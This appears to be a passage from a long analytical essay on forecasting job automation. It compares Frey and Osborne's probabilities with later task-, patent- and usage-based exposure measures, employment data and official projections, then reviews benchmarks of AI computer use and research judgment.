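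Frey and Osborne were much vaguer about the date than about the percentage. They wrote that the high-risk occupations were potentially automatable over an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". They also suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, in which transport, office and production work would be automated first. Automation would then slow while engineers worked on perception and manipulation, and a second wave would follow once they overcame the creative and social bottlenecks.

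The method does not support that timeline. The labellers judged whether existing equipment could do a job, so a probability of 0.9 rather than 0.6 means more confidence that the job belongs with those labelled automatable, not that it will be automated sooner. Coelli and Borland also thought the apparent slowdown was probably a statistical artefact. Frey and Osborne had inferred it from the small number of occupations with middling probabilities, but a model of this kind, trained on a nearly even split of ones and zeros, tends to push probabilities towards 0 and 1.

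Frey and Osborne assessed the feasibility of automating jobs by looking at separate bottlenecks, and did not claim to forecast adoption. They left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public acceptance, and did not estimate how long engineers would need to overcome each bottleneck. They also left out partial automation, counting a job as automatable only if machines could do all of it. A forecast of when machines will be used has to account for what they left out.

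### Why another study found 9%

The best-known objection is that people with the same job title do different things. One bookkeeper may enter figures all day while another spends half the week explaining them to clients. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, tried to account for such differences and found that an average of 9% of jobs were automatable across 21 countries, ranging from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria.

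Their method began with an international survey in which workers reported the tasks they did. For the United States, as Coelli and Borland explain, the economists estimated how these reports were related to Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities, then used that relationship to calculate a probability for each worker. *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage, 2017) reported that allowing for the range of tasks within occupations reduced the share of US jobs at risk from 38% to 9%. In this comparison, Frey and Osborne's occupation-based approach gives the 38% figure, using the same 70% threshold. An article from the think tank Policy Network suggests that workers specialise in the parts of their occupation that are hard to automate.

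Coelli and Borland doubted that differences between workers explained the fall, so it may not be good evidence for dividing jobs more finely. The survey data covered a fixed set of tasks and only 39 broad occupational groups, so they missed many of the differences between occupations. Losing that information can lower the share above a risk threshold even if the average risk stays the same.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two occupations employ equally many people and have automation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. If the threshold for high risk is 0.7, half the workers are above it. But if survey data put both occupations in one group and contain nothing that distinguishes them, every worker gets a probability of about 0.6. The share at high risk then falls from 50% to zero without any new evidence about what machines can do.

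According to The Economist's *A study finds nearly half of jobs are vulnerable to automation*, a later OECD study that also used a survey of workers' skills found that 14% of jobs in 32 countries had at least a 70% chance of automation, and another 32% had a chance between 50% and 70%. The share of jobs counted as vulnerable is therefore 14% with a cutoff of 70%, or 46% with a cutoff of 50%.

Arntz and her colleagues were right that jobs vary within an occupation, and a forecaster should take that into account. But the gap between 47% and 9% doesn't measure how much they vary. The US figure of 9% also isn't an independent check on Frey and Osborne's 47%, because it depends on their probabilities and therefore on the same 70 labels.

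### The dispute over the labels

Coelli and Borland mainly criticised those labels. Frey and Osborne had marked accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although O*NET's list of their tasks includes interviewing workers, supervising audits and advising management on changes. The labellers had also assumed that the necessary data would be available, but collecting information is a large part of many skilled jobs, and was of average or greater importance in 12 of the 13 non-routine cognitive occupations that the labellers marked as automatable. Coelli and Borland also suspected that technology experts tend to overestimate the effects of technology.

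They also found a problem with the dexterity variables. If dexterity is a bottleneck, jobs that need more of it should be harder to automate. But among the 70 labelled occupations, the dexterity variables had no clear relation to the labels. Across almost all 702 occupations, jobs that needed more dexterity had higher probabilities of automation.

This is less damaging than it looks, because jobs that need a lot of dexterity often need little originality or persuasion and may score high for that reason. When Coelli and Borland put all nine variables into one simple model of the labels, greater manual dexterity and more cramped work made a label of 1 less likely, as Frey and Osborne's theory requires, but greater finger dexterity made it more likely. Seventy labels are probably too few to separate the effects of nine overlapping variables.

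Coelli and Borland also raised a concern more relevant to split forecasts, that the algorithm may not have been flexible enough to learn that a single bottleneck can prevent automation. If it wasn't, an easy part of a job may have offset a hard one in its predictions.

A decade after their original study, Frey and Osborne replied in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* to economists who judge a job by the fraction of its tasks that machines can do, using lamplighters as an example. Electric lights first made the lamplighter's job so simple that children could do it on their way to school, and then engineers moved the switches to substations. This automated the job without robots that could carry ladders and climb lampposts. Counting a lamplighter's tasks would have led to the conclusion that machines could not do the job.

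The lamplighters' story shows that a redesign can avoid a bottleneck, but forecasters can't use it to predict which jobs people will redesign, or when. It also doesn't answer the criticism of the labels, because claiming that a redesign could make accountants unnecessary is different from claiming that existing equipment can do what accountants do.

### Measures based on tasks, patents and use

Several later studies label single tasks instead of whole occupations, so that a mistake about one task affects the results less. In 2019, Duckworth, Graham and Osborne asked experts in machine learning and robotics how automatable particular tasks were. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From Occupations to Tasks*, had five experts label about 13,200 task descriptions from American, European and Australian databases and trained a language model to extend the labels to other tasks. Of the 5,060 tasks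 from O*NET, the experts considered 32% fully automatable and 50% partly automatable, and expected the remaining 19% to stay with people. Frey and Osborne's yes-or-no labels had no category for partial automation. Xu and colleagues concluded that about a quarter of O*NET occupations were at substantial risk.

Michael Webb used patents instead of expert opinion. He compared their wording with descriptions of workers' tasks and produced separate scores for software, robots and AI. These scores can distinguish a job exposed to robots from one exposed to AI, which a single probability can't do. But a patent shows only that someone has claimed an invention, not that it works well enough for a hotel or an office to buy it. Edward Felten and colleagues linked progress in AI to the abilities that O*NET lists, then added up the results for each occupation.

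The most influential measure for language models comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. They counted a task as exposed if a language model could cut the time a person needs for it by at least half without lowering quality. Human raters and GPT-4 applied this test to O*NET's tasks and work activities, using three main categories:

- **E0:** a language model does not halve the time.
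- **E1:** a chatbot alone can halve the time.
- **E2:** additional software built on the model, including tools for images, could halve the time.

The strictest score, α, is the share of tasks in E1. The widest, ζ, is the share in E1 or E2. The main score, β, gives E2 tasks half weight:

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

If an occupation has ten equally important tasks, two rated E1 and four rated E2, then α is 20%, β is 40% and ζ is 60%. Using β, their main score, Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed.

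Relative to chance, humans and GPT-4 agreed much better about possible software than about chatbots alone, although they had to imagine the software. On α, they gave the same answer for 81% of tasks. But humans put only about 15% of tasks in E1 and GPT-4 about 14%, and two raters who chose that many tasks at random would agree 75% of the time. On ζ, the wide measure, humans and GPT-4 agreed 82% of the time, when chance would have given about 50%.

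The test also treats manipulation and judgment differently. Eloundou and colleagues told raters to mark tasks as unexposed if they needed hands or a lot of personal contact, so the score can't show whether robots are getting better at manipulation. But they counted prescribing allergy medicine as an E2 task even though a doctor still had to make the final decision, so a task can be exposed while its judgment is left entirely to a person. They did not forecast when the software would arrive or when employers would adopt it, and did not distinguish tools that help workers from tools that replace them.

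Other researchers start from how people use AI. Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) matched conversations with Microsoft's Copilot to work activities to see how often users sought help with each activity and how well Copilot handled it. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) developed a measure at Anthropic called observed exposure, which combines estimates of what language models could do with records of how people use Claude. The measure gives more weight to use for work and to tasks that people hand over completely.

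These measures include some evidence of adoption, but they mix it with feasibility. Few conversations about a task may mean that the model does it badly, that workers haven't tried it, or that they use another company's product. Employers may need just as many workers even when there are many conversations, because the workers may only be getting help. The table shows how the main measures treat each part of a job.

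| Measure | Sensing | Manipulation | Judgment | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autor, Levy and Murnane | Not separate | Manual tasks | Mainly non-routine cognitive tasks | Not scored |
| Frey and Osborne | Named, but no variable of its own | Dexterity and cramped work | Creative and social variables | Left out |
| Xu and colleagues | Not separate | Raters consider dexterity | Raters consider social, creative and ethical demands | Left out |
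| Webb | Not separate | Robot patents | Software and AI patents | Not scored |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Text, plus still images with added software | Counts as unexposed | Can count as exposed even if a person decides | Left out |
| Tomlinson and colleagues | Not separate | Only advice about physical work | Help that users request | Use of Copilot |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | Not separate | Outside what a language model does | Work that users give to Claude | Use of Claude, especially for whole tasks |

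### How two measures rank the same job in opposite ways

Frey and Osborne's algorithm gave writers and authors a 3.8% probability of automation, in the lowest fifth of occupations. This fitted their belief that highly creative work was unlikely to be automated for decades. However, the algorithm gave technical writers, whom they had labelled automatable, a probability of 89%.

Ten years later, the human raters in the study by Eloundou and colleagues gave writers and authors a β of 82.5%, the second-highest score of any occupation. Their ζ was 100%, meaning that a language model with suitable software could at least halve the time for every task. Since β is halfway between α and ζ, the α for writers must be 65%. A chatbot alone could therefore at least halve the time for about two-thirds of their tasks, and the rest needed extra software.

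The ratings for dishwashers moved in the other direction. Frey and Osborne labelled the job automatable, and their algorithm gave it a 77% probability of automation. Eloundou and colleagues found that none of its tasks were exposed. Writing therefore looked much safer than dishwashing in the earlier study and much more exposed in the later one.

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne: probability of full automation | Eloundou and colleagues: exposure to language models |
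|---|---|---|
| Writers and authors | 3.8% | 82.5% (β) |
| Mathematicians | 4.7% | 100% (ζ) |
| Dishwashers | 77% | No exposed tasks |
| Cement masons | 94% | No exposed tasks |

Part of the reversal reflects a real change in technology, because language models could do writing tasks that earlier software could not. The rest arises because the studies asked different questions. Frey and Osborne asked whether computers and robots of any kind could do the entire job, while Eloundou and colleagues asked only whether language models could save time. A score of zero for dishwashers is therefore no evidence that robots can't wash dishes. The 82.5% for writers is not the chance that the job will disappear, because a writer whose tasks all took half as long would still have to do them.

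In their later essay, Frey and Osborne thought AI could replace people in many online conversations and in creative work that recombines existing ideas, but not in long relationships built on personal contact or in radically new art. They changed their view of perception and manipulation much less, and still considered jobs that depend on them relatively safe. In a forecast that dates judgment and manipulation separately, this would have changed the date for a writer's judgment but not for a dishwasher's manual work. The essay soon became outdated, because Frey and Osborne thought language models might already be near their upper limit, and the models have improved greatly since.

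## Exposure scores compared with later employment

Frey and Osborne rated dishwashers and cement masons as far more automatable than writers and mathematicians, while Eloundou and colleagues' ratings reverse that order. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) reports that between 2019 and 2024, US employment fell by 16% for mathematicians and 8% for dishwashers, and rose by 4% for writers and 5% for cement masons. If a high score means that jobs will disappear, each ranking was right about only one job in each pair.

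Researchers have mostly used employment to check the scores because governments count workers by occupation every year, but neither set of scores was meant to forecast employment.

### Occupations that writers had named as threatened

Handel's study for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2022) tested specific examples rather than exposure scores. He took 27 occupations that widely cited works on robots and AI had named as vulnerable, along with radiologists, and checked whether employment in them had begun to fall faster. Total employment in the occupations he could follow grew by 7.5% between 2008 and 2018, compared with 6.6% for all US jobs.

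Handel divided the list by the technology involved. Earlier computing had largely not affected ten of the occupations, including fast-food workers, translators and cleaners, and their employment grew by 13.9%. Office software, websites and online shopping had already affected the other 17, including cashiers, journalists and ticket agents. Employment in this group grew by only 2.7%, and it included most of the occupations with steep declines. Telemarketing jobs fell by 51%, which the Bureau's researchers attributed mostly to do-not-call registers and caller ID.

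Handel also compared Frey and Osborne's 47% with the historical record. Occupations that lost more than 45% of their jobs between 1999 and 2018 lost 4.4 million in total, or 3.8% of all jobs in 1999. This is good evidence against expecting 47% of jobs to vanish in twenty years, but Frey and Osborne estimated what machines could potentially do. Handel's list also can't settle whether their scores rank occupations well, because it consists of striking examples chosen by writers, while the scores cover every occupation.

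### Risk scores and employment from 2019 to 2024

Broady, Dunson and Barr, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the National Bankers Association, tested the scores. They took the 40 highest-scoring and 40 lowest-scoring occupations from Tomlinson and colleagues' study of Copilot conversations. They matched 70 of these to Frey and Osborne's probabilities, sorted them into Frey and Osborne's three risk groups, and calculated how employment and wages had changed. The medians in the table below come from the percentages they list for each occupation.

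| Risk group | Occupations | Mean change in employment | Median change in employment | Occupations that shrank | Mean rise in wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.7 or more) | 36 | −3% | −3.5% | 21 | 26% |
| Moderate (0.3 to 0.7) | 18 | −6% | −7.5% | 11 | 21% |
| Low (below 0.3) | 16 | +8% | +0.5% | 8 | 22% |

The low-risk group had the highest mean change in employment, which is consistent with Frey and Osborne's scores. But half of the occupations in the group shrank, and a few large gains, such as a 55% rise in the number of prosthodontists (dentists who fit crowns and false teeth), raised its mean considerably.

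A single occupation explains why the moderate-risk group did worse on average than the high-risk group, despite having lower risk scores. The number of fashion and other models, a job with a risk score of 0.98, rose by 131%. Without that occupation, the mean for the high-risk group is also about −6%.

The spread in employment changes within the high-risk group is much larger than any difference between groups. Among jobs with risk scores of at least 0.9, employment fell by 51% for telemarketers and 47% for switchboard operators, but rose by 5% for roofers and 28% for industrial truck operators, who drive forklifts and similar vehicles. Knowing only that a job was in the high-risk group therefore gave a poor idea of how its employment would change.

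Broady and colleagues also compared occupations with high and low Copilot scores. Total employment rose by about 4% in the high-scoring group and fell by about 1% in the low-scoring group. Large-scale replacement by language models would produce the opposite pattern, but this is a weak test of the Copilot scores as forecasts. Tomlinson and colleagues calculated the scores from conversations in 2024, at the end of the period, and ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022. The pandemic also cut employment in the low-scoring group by 9.5% in one year. Between 2023 and 2024, when language models were widely available, employment fell by about 0.5% in the high-scoring group and grew by 2.4% in the low-scoring group. One year is too short to tell whether that was the start of a trend.

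### Separating desk work from physical work

A forecaster who estimates separately when judgment and manipulation will be automated would divide the 36 high-risk occupations into groups. Software that handles language should threaten telemarketers' jobs long before it threatens roofers' jobs. The Copilot score roughly separates these occupations because it is high for language-based work and close to zero for most physical work.

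The high-risk group in Broady and colleagues' data splits into two by Copilot score, although they did not make this division themselves. Fifteen of the occupations score 0.35 or more and are mostly desk and service jobs, such as proofreaders, brokerage clerks and hotel porters. The other 21 score 0.03 or less and are mostly physical jobs, such as dishwashers, roofers and logging equipment operators.

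| High-risk occupations | Median change in employment | Mean change | Mean change without models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 with high Copilot scores | −7% | −1.7% | −11% |
| 21 with low Copilot scores | −2% | −3.0% | −3.0% |

The medians fit the idea that desk jobs would disappear first. The means show the opposite order, again because of models, who are among the high scorers. In a rank test, which uses only the order of the 36 changes and so gives models no special weight, the difference is not unusual. Randomly assigned Copilot scores would produce a difference at least this large about six times in ten.

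The comparison also gives small and large occupations equal weight and leaves out every job in the middle of the Copilot ranking. It covers a period when the pandemic affected restaurants, travel and building sites in different ways. Several of the largest declines began long before language models. According to Handel, the number of switchboard operators fell by 71% between 1999 and 2018, and the number of telephone operators by 90%. Even a clear gap between the two groups would therefore have been poor evidence about the effects of recent AI. A proper test would need separate scores for sensing, manipulation and judgment, fixed before the period began, and a much larger set of occupations.

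### Young workers and exposed occupations since 2025

Employers who need fewer people often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, so the first effects may appear among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for such effects in monthly payroll records from ADP, the largest provider of payroll software in the United States. In occupations exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 16% in relative terms by September 2025, while employment of experienced workers in the same occupations was stable.

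A relative decline of 16% means that these young people's employment fell that far behind the comparison, which can happen through slower hiring even if none of them lost a job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for shocks to individual firms, so a bad year at a few large employers can't explain the result. The pattern also remained when they left out technology firms and jobs that people can do remotely. It was concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than assisting with it, which is the best reason to suspect AI. But something else could still have reduced demand for beginners in those occupations, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their evidence only as "consistent with" an effect of AI.

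Studies of whole occupations could easily miss a change of this kind. If workers aged 22 to 25 made up a tenth of an occupation (an invented figure), a 16% fall in their employment would reduce the occupation's total by only 1.6%, which is small compared with the ordinary ups and downs in the Chicago data. The finding also suggests that a forecast for a single job may need different dates for beginners and experienced staff. Perhaps beginners do more of the work that a manager can specify in writing, while senior staff handle the exceptions, but the payroll records do not show who did which tasks.

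Other recent evidence is mixed. The Daily Herald reported that combined employment in 17 of 18 AI-exposed occupations fell by 1.6% in the year to May 2025, the second annual fall in a row, while total US employment rose by 0.8%. Customer service representatives alone lost 130,180 jobs, or 4.8%. The 1.6% figure excludes medical secretaries, whose numbers were growing quickly along with health care. Excluding them is understandable, but it removes an exposed occupation that grew.

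The Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale University, updated its analysis of AI and the labour market in August 2026. *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the lab's researchers could not clearly connect the amount of AI use with changes in employment or unemployment. The mix of occupations also had not begun to shift in a way that clearly matched the use of AI at work.

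*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study from the investment firm Apollo Global Management, also found no detectable effect on employment, but it did find one on pay. Edlich and Slok used records of how people use Claude to divide 321 occupations into more and less exposed groups, then compared wage growth in the two groups before and after 2023. Real wage growth in the highly exposed occupations fell by 6.7%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, by contrast, had found that employers adjusted mainly through employment rather than pay.

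The loss of junior staff can't easily reconcile the two results, because juniors usually earn less than their colleagues and losing them should raise an occupation's average wage. The Apollo estimate also assumes that wages in both groups would have followed parallel paths without AI, which is doubtful for years that include a pandemic and high inflation. Edlich and Slok found the largest effect, a 24.3% decline, among service workers, and no significant effect among top earners. If AI were responsible, we might expect it to have affected well-paid desk workers too.

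Workers with the same exposure score can also fare differently. Smith (2026) reported in the Pew Research Center's *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* that men's employment had grown faster than women's in the most exposed occupations, largely because of workers without a bachelor's degree.

### Official projections as a rival forecast

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' ten-year employment projections, which cover about 800 occupations, are a natural alternative to the exposure scores. Its economists first project the size of each industry, then estimate how many people it will employ in each occupation. They allow for an ageing population, trade and consumer demand, which exposure scores leave out.

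In its employment projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that technology will progress at its historical rate and makes further adjustments only where the evidence is convincing (*Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*). The Bureau acknowledges that AI may now make progress faster than in the past. If it does, the projections will miss the change because they rely mainly on past trends.

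Handel's tables give the Bureau's projected growth and the actual growth from 2008 to 2018 for 26 of the threatened occupations. The projections missed by about 15 percentage points on average. If the Bureau had projected 10.1% growth for every occupation, the rate it expected for the whole economy, the average miss would have been about 18 points, so studying the occupations reduced the error by about a fifth. The Bureau was much worse at spotting declines. Twelve of the 26 occupations shrank, but it had projected a decline for only four of them. For example, it expected jobs for ticket agents to grow by 8%, but they fell by 21%.

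Even when the Bureau of Labor Statistics anticipated a technology, it could underestimate the effect on employment. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025) describes how the Bureau's economists adjusted their model for digital cameras and projected that the number of photographic process workers would fall by 23.6% between 2004 and 2014. The number fell by 67%, from 86,300 to 28,800. But the Bureau chose not to adjust its projections for self-driving trucks in the 2010s, and the number of truck drivers kept growing.

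The Bureau's projections can be compared directly with Frey and Osborne's risk estimates for the 11 occupations that appear in both Handel's tables and the Chicago study. The Bureau's projections for 2019 to 2029 had a rank correlation of 0.28 with actual employment growth up to 2024, where 1 would be a perfect ordering and 0 no relationship. Ranking the same occupations from Frey and Osborne's lowest risk to their highest gives a correlation of −0.06. With only 11 occupations, a correlation would have to reach about 0.6 before chance became an unlikely explanation, so neither result is good evidence that the forecast was better than chance. The Bureau also made its projections several years after Frey and Osborne, with more information, and only half of the projection period had passed by 2024.

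Interpreters and translators account for much of the Bureau's poor performance in that comparison. In its 2019 to 2029 projections, the Bureau expected their number to grow by 20%, from 77,400 to 92,900, because global business would need more translation. By 2024 the number had fallen to 75,300. According to *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026), the Bureau now expects growth of only 1.7% over the following decade, partly because AI has made translators more productive. These yearly revisions help people choosing a career, but anyone scoring the forecasts has to keep the original ones.

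The Bureau of Labor Statistics' latest *Employment Projections* (2026) put growth in total employment at 3.5% from 2025 to 2035. The Bureau expects office and administrative jobs to fall by 4.0% and computer and mathematical jobs to grow by 7.3%, although AI can already do a good deal of the work in both. TechInformed points out that customer service representatives and web developers are both in the Bureau's highest category of AI exposure, but the Bureau projects a 5% fall for the first and growth of nearly 4% for the second. It expects computers to handle more customer service conversations, and demand for AI systems to create work in computer occupations as a whole.

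More generally, exposure scores are almost uncorrelated with official employment projections. College Transitions' *Careers AI Will Reshape, Not Replace*, an analysis on a college-advice website, compared a combined exposure index with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projected growth from 2024 to 2034 for 744 occupations and found a correlation of 0.06. This could mean that the forecasts disagree about which jobs will shrink, or that exposure has little to do with shrinking. It doesn't show which forecast will prove right. The forecasts also aren't fully independent, because slides from the Bureau show that its economists used published exposure scores to choose which occupations to study for AI effects.

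The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) combines five exposure scores into four levels, from low to very high. The Bureau warns against reading exposure scores as forecasts and lists their limitations. All five sources treat a job as a bundle of independent tasks, abilities or activities and ignore bottlenecks, so none of them applies anything like the rule that a job's automation date is the latest of its dates for sensing, manipulation, judgment and adoption.

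### Why employment is an imperfect test

Employment can rise while machines take over a large part of the work. If machines save a share *s* of the labour needed for each unit of output, and output grows by a share *g*, employment changes by

(1 + *g*)(1 − *s*) − 1

and stays the same when *g* = *s*/(1 − *s*). A machine that saves a fifth of the labour leaves employment unchanged if output grows by a quarter. One that saves half the labour does so only if output doubles. Lower prices can bring about some of that growth, and a larger population adds more. Handel suggests this may have happened with financial advice. Automated advisers have existed since the early 2000s, yet the number of human advisers rose by 30% between 2008 and 2018, perhaps because cheaper advice brought in clients who could not have afforded it before.

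Employers can also rearrange tasks. Handel cites a study by Dana Remus and Frank Levy, which found that lawyers spend only about 4% of their billed hours reviewing documents, the task most open to automation. If software did all of it, a law firm could give its lawyers other work for those hours. An exposure score could therefore correctly rate document review as automatable without predicting how many lawyers will be employed.

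Falling employment is just as ambiguous. The number of maids and housekeeping cleaners fell by 8% between 2019 and 2024, but the occupation's Copilot score is only 0.01, so language models can hardly explain the drop. Employment in the occupation had hardly changed between 2008 and 2018, although robot vacuums had been on sale since 2002.

A machine may work and still go unused. In 2012 a San Francisco start-up demonstrated a machine that reportedly made 350 complete hamburgers an hour and would pay for itself in less than a year. Some observers concluded that automation could cut fast-food employment by 25% to 50% by about 2030. Fast-food employment grew by almost 30% between 2008 and 2018. That growth counts against the forecast of fewer jobs, but it doesn't show whether the machine made good hamburgers or why restaurants did not buy it.

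## Tests of sensing and judgment in work done on a screen

Employment figures arrive late and reflect many causes. Researchers can learn sooner what machines can do by testing them on the work itself. In desk work, manipulation amounts to typing and clicking, so the abilities left to test are mainly sensing and judgment. If this division of abilities is sound, researchers should be able to measure the two separately and find out which is more advanced.

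### Reading and operating a screen

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares several kinds of work on a common scale. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time. The length is how long the task takes a skilled person. For a model with horizon *h* and a task of length *t*, METR assumes

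P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(*h*/*t*)))

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When METR had only overall scores, it used a β of about 0.6, so that doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

In early 2025, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on programming, science questions and mathematics contests. On tests of operating software and websites, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. If the horizon is 100 minutes for text and 2 minutes for computer use, the formula gives a model an 88% chance of completing a task that takes a person ten minutes in text, and a 20% chance on the screen. Both horizons were growing at similar rates. Closing a fifty-fold gap takes between five and six doublings, or nearly two years at four months per doubling. That is about how far behind METR judged computer use to be.

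The difficulty seems to have been in acting on what was on the screen, step after step, since poor vision alone can't explain that gap. OSWorld, which tests how well a model controls a computer by looking at its screen, had traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. But models did just as badly on WebArena, where they could read the structure of a web page as text. They were also fairly good at understanding video. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes.

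AI systems then improved very quickly at using computers. In a survey reviewed by Epoch AI, a research group, 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. The best OSWorld score when they made their forecasts was 24.5%. Their median forecast for the end of the year was 60%, and the actual result was 72.6%, about the same as the 72% that people score. However, the tasks are short. *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, written when the best systems scored a little over 40%, gives a median time of about 112 seconds for a person to complete one. According to Epoch AI, about a third of the tasks involve more than one application, and all of them run on Linux with free software, which few offices use.

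新智元's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. On the 25 public games, it needed 64% fewer actions than the human baseline. People play these games by sight, but a program can receive each screen as a grid of numbers, so a perfect score is better evidence of reasoning than of vision. Theo Browne, a developer who tested the model before its release, disliked it but still found it extraordinarily good at using a computer.

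### Complete freelance projects

Jobs on a screen usually last longer than two minutes, and the worker gets no score at the end. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects, including animations, floor plans, data analysis and product designs. Professionals supplied the client's brief, the input files and the finished work. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200.

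Three evaluators compared the AI's work with the professional's and decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The best agent reached 2.5% in October 2025, or six of 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. The current rate is probably higher, since Anthropic announced a successor in November with improvements in coding, reasoning and vision (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

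Part of the rise came from better test conditions. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave agents a desktop with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours for each project. It also added a second agent that criticised the work until the work passed its review or the budget ran out. The index therefore measures what the whole system can do, which is what an employer would care about, but it measures progress in the underlying model less directly.

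The evaluators' 94.4% agreement rate is also weaker evidence of reliable judgment than it seems, because they rejected almost all of the work. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of the work would agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the AI's work became more complex, and acceptable work is now common enough for disagreements to affect the score.

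The index tests judgment, since meeting a vague brief takes a good deal of it, but many of the 2025 failures look like failures of sensing. Agents delivered floor plans that did not match the sketches and houses that changed appearance between views. Mazeika and colleagues attributed many failures to the agents' inability to check and correct their own work, especially when checking meant looking at something or trying it out. When an agent submits a wrong floor plan, an outsider can't tell whether it failed to see the mismatch or never looked for one.

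One comparison comes close to separating sensing from judgment. Mazeika and colleagues ran GPT-5 on the same projects with a text command line and with a screen it could see and click. It completed 1.7% of projects with the command line and 0.8% with the screen. The difference is about two projects, so it shows only that access to a screen did not help much in 2025.

In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety described computer use as AI agents' weakest skill, although models had matched people on OSWorld months earlier. These findings are consistent if short chores in simple programs are much easier than inspecting a building in 3D software. GPT-5.5, for example, submitted an attractive AI-generated picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the actual 3D model was malformed. An automated judge had to open the model to catch this. The automated judge that the Center tried accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's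 projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%.

The Center also found that success did not fall as projects took people longer. Models finished in minutes some coding and digital art projects that would take a person hours, but could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly. METR's time horizon therefore doesn't work for this mixture of jobs. A forecaster can extrapolate a horizon for programming, but needs to know what kind of sensing a project requires before predicting anything about freelance work in general.

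### Two tests of research judgment

A test can isolate judgment more cleanly by removing everything else, as *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) does with written proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and rated one proposal at least two points above the other. A model has to pick the proposal in each pair that the researcher preferred.

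Claude Fable 5 did best, with 60%, and most other models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Baig and colleagues combined the scores that other researchers gave each proposal and estimated that experienced researchers would score 77%. For the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. With only 92 pairs, a model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so the test can miss a moderate improvement. Still, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

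Some of the shortfall comes from how models weighed the proposals rather than from poor taste. Baig and colleagues found that models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question, although the instructions told them not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but its overall score of 60% implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. When the team removed the question, models did 17 points better on those 18 pairs.

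Before discussion, and without selecting for confidence, the researchers who supplied the human labels agreed with one another only 53% of the time. A commenter on the forum LessWrong calculated that each researcher in *TASTE* spent about ten minutes on a proposal, and doubted that this was long enough to form a considered opinion. The benchmark shows that models don't share experienced researchers' preferences, but nobody has carried out the proposals to see whether those preferences were right.

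Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured judgment by results instead of opinions. They gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing data for training a language model. The model or expert decided which experiment to run and what to conclude from it, and a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful graphics processor. A model that reaches the expert's final score in 20 hours of processor time, when the expert needed 40, has a compute multiplier of 2.

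Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It was compared with the best human attempt on each problem, out of about three on average, not with the best of the 24 experts overall. An average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether isolating judgment had distorted it. Claude Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.80 when it did both the thinking and the coding, and 0.84 when another copy did the coding. The similar results are encouraging for anyone who wants to measure the parts of a job separately, although the uncertainty is too wide to rule out a fairly large difference.

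The two tests give different results even for the same model. Claude Opus 5 was near chance at choosing between proposals, but had a multiplier of 1.12 on four of the experimental problems, about level with the best experts. This is partly because the tests measure different decisions. *TastyBench toward measuring research taste in LLM* distinguishes strategic taste, which is choosing a problem to work on, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it. Baig and colleagues tested something close to strategic taste, while Jaffe and Sherburn fixed the problem in advance and tested tactical taste.

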